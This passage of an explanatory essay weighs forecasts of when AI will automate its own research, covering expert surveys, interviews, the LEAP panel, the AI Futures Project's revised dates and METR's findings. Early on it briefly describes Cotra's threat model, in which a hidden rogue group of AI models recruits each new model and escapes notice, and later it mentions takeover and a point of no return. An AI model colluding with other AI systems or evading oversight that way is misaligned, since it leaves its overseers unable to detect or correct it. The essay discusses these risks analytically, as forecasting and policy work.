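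Smith's summary shows how hard that discussion is to settle. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as quickly as it did at mathematics, because results in both fields can be checked quickly.

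The July attack gives Smith's doubt some support, since it happened without an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks a hidden group could also wait through years of slower progress, recruiting each new model as it appeared. Real-time monitoring and human command of weapons would be worthwhile whether or not such an explosion occurs, so governments don't need to settle the argument about self-improvement before adopting them.

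But an explosion would make several steps in Cotra's pathway more likely at once. Staff would have less time to notice a rogue group, and the company would have more reason to hand its work to AI. Cotra accepts that slower progress gives people more chances to catch one, but she thinks twice as much time might not be enough.

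## What experts forecast, and how far to trust it

How much time people have to catch a rogue group depends partly on when AI can do its own research. Researchers have tried to forecast this by surveying large groups, interviewing small ones, polling a standing panel, extrapolating trends and writing scenarios. These methods have different weaknesses, and the resulting forecasts are often about different events.

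### AI authors in 2023

The best-known large survey is now mostly of historical interest because it dates from late 2023, before AI agents were ordinary tools. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority thought this argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question assumed that research was already automated, so the answers don't show when respondents expected that to happen.

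The survey's forecasts also depend heavily on wording. When the researchers asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. A large sample reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't remove an error that the question causes.

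### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews are better for learning why people hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster research would make every other AI risk worse.

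People can call something a severe risk without expecting it to happen. In 16 of the 25 interviews, interviewees also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 must have both called it a severe risk and given reasons to doubt it.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts can rarely recognise such an idea in advance.

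The two groups also work in very different cultures. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss AI self-improvement, and one said that working at a lab had shown him how often past objections to AI progress turned out to be false. Academics said their culture rewards criticism and that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

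Company staff may know more but have reasons to exaggerate, since their employers depend on investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academics have the opposite incentive if scepticism protects their reputation or funding. The interviews can't show how far each group's views reflect knowledge rather than incentives.

The figure of 20 out of 25 also can't serve as an estimate for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14 percent took part. They found some by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. The interviewer also asked about the "AI 2027" scenario before asking about risk, which may have led people to think of a fast takeoff.

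Some of the counts are uncertain too. The study's summary reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models to themselves, but its results section reports half of the 20 who gave clear answers. The difference may come from how the study treated mixed answers, which Claude helped classify.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project that surveys the same groups every month so researchers can see how opinions change and check short-term forecasts against events. The groups include experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. LEAP defines "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

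The panel gave its latest forecasts for AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

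The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, combining the two expert medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and even odds only some years later.

An earlier question caused a similar confusion. The panel's organisers asked what percentage of panellists would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23 percent. The organisers first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected. An expert could be certain that 23 percent of panellists will choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

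The most recent wave with published results, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes one, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
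| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the risk is about 12 times as high by 2030 and five times as high over the longer periods. But these figures don't estimate the risk of loss of control, since the forecast outcome and loss of control could each happen without the other.

Both waves show what the panel thought in the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's report on Anthropic. Panel members may have changed their minds since.

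### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The AI Futures Project uses both scenarios and trend models. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible future period by period, then discarded the first version and rewrote it. A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, and readers can later check its details against what happened, but each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true.

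The title also misled some readers. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If a forecast gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80 percent chance that AGI does not arrive that year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. By July, preliminary data had raised that figure to about 75 percent.

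The group's models started from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, the remainder doubles from 0.5 to 1, and another doubling would bring uplift to 3.

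That August update barely changed the group's dates and left them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they moved their forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

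METR's report influenced them most. From its estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
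| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods behind them share evidence and assumptions. Several draw on data from Anthropic, including automation levels that Claude assigned. Davidson's model gives its date only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

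The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If its tentative estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration holds across that range, AI's effect would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. One version of the group's forecast uses 1.2 as the figure for May, so at the low end AI's effect would not have grown since then.

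The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few model runs that happened to match the new estimate, which the model as a whole had failed to predict. An attempt to find out why it failed was inconclusive. When the runs also had to match the figure for May, the predicted date moved later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He warns that when progress is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the forecast date a long way.

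### Several events called "timelines"

The forecasting group Sentinel revised its date as well, moving superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Its forecast sounds much like Jack Clark's and the others, but they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading AI model can train its own successor without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
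| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best people without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |

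An AI might train a successor without help but do it worse than a good human team. That would fulfil Clark's forecast but not the AI Futures Project's. A company might also prefer AI researchers to human ones and still get better results by employing both.

The second and third events could also be years apart. At CSET's workshop, some participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other work. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the real world. The forecast that AI could beat experts at nearly everything before 2028 leaves little time for either.

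None of the events in the table is a loss of control, so Christiano's estimate of the risk of a takeover within a year and Clark's 60 percent are forecasts of different events. Mowshowitz also distinguishes a visible takeover from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could pass unnoticed before any visible takeover.

### Past accuracy

Over the past year and a half, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Their incentives are a good reason to check their claims but,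 given this record, not to dismiss them.

The standing panel has made some large errors. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is a noisy measure of general progress.

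Experts also underestimated progress on software tasks, and this miss is harder to explain away. In spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. During the survey, METR measured a time horizon of three hours and six minutes at that success rate. Even if that horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours by early 2027.

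One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues came closer by extending METR's trend. He assumed that time horizons at 50 percent success would double every four months, and guessed that AI needed about five more doublings to reach 40 hours, a working week. That implied spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached about that length by November 2026. The same trend appears in Clark's argument, the panel's questions and the AI Futures Project's earlier models, so if it stopped, many forecasts that seem separate would be wrong at once.

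Forecasters who predict capabilities well may not predict loss of control as well, because it also depends on how companies and governments respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not.

Forecasting in general has a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. Nobody has a comparable record on permanent loss of control, because it has never happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or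 beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to other kinds, including questions about what would happen if AI progressed rapidly.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

In January 2026, CSET reported that new data on automated research might not lead the two sides to agree, because each has assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. For example, if an AI model is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress would conclude that it lacks general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress would blame the software connecting the model to the computer, and predict rapid improvement once developers fix it.

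Some experts expect each research task that AI takes over to speed up the automation of the rest. Others think AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so quick progress now only means it will reach the difficult ones sooner.

Behind these readings are different pictures of how automation works, and CSET describes four:

- AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and capability explodes.
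- AI does a growing share of the research, but the gains are too small to sustain themselves, and progress levels off.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do.

The recent growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads fits all four pictures. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track the work that people still do. The third picture is probably right if the same few tasks remain year after year, while the fourth looks more likely if people's work keeps changing without disappearing. The first two may be impossible to distinguish until AI does nearly everything, when there could be little time left to act on the answer.

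CSET still recommends collecting the data, and evidence can change forecasters' minds. METR's report led the AI Futures Project to move its date for an intelligence explosion by more than a year, though the group already expected one to happen. A harder test for forecasters is to say in advance what would prove them wrong, as Clark has done. If no AI can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency and that further progress needs human invention.
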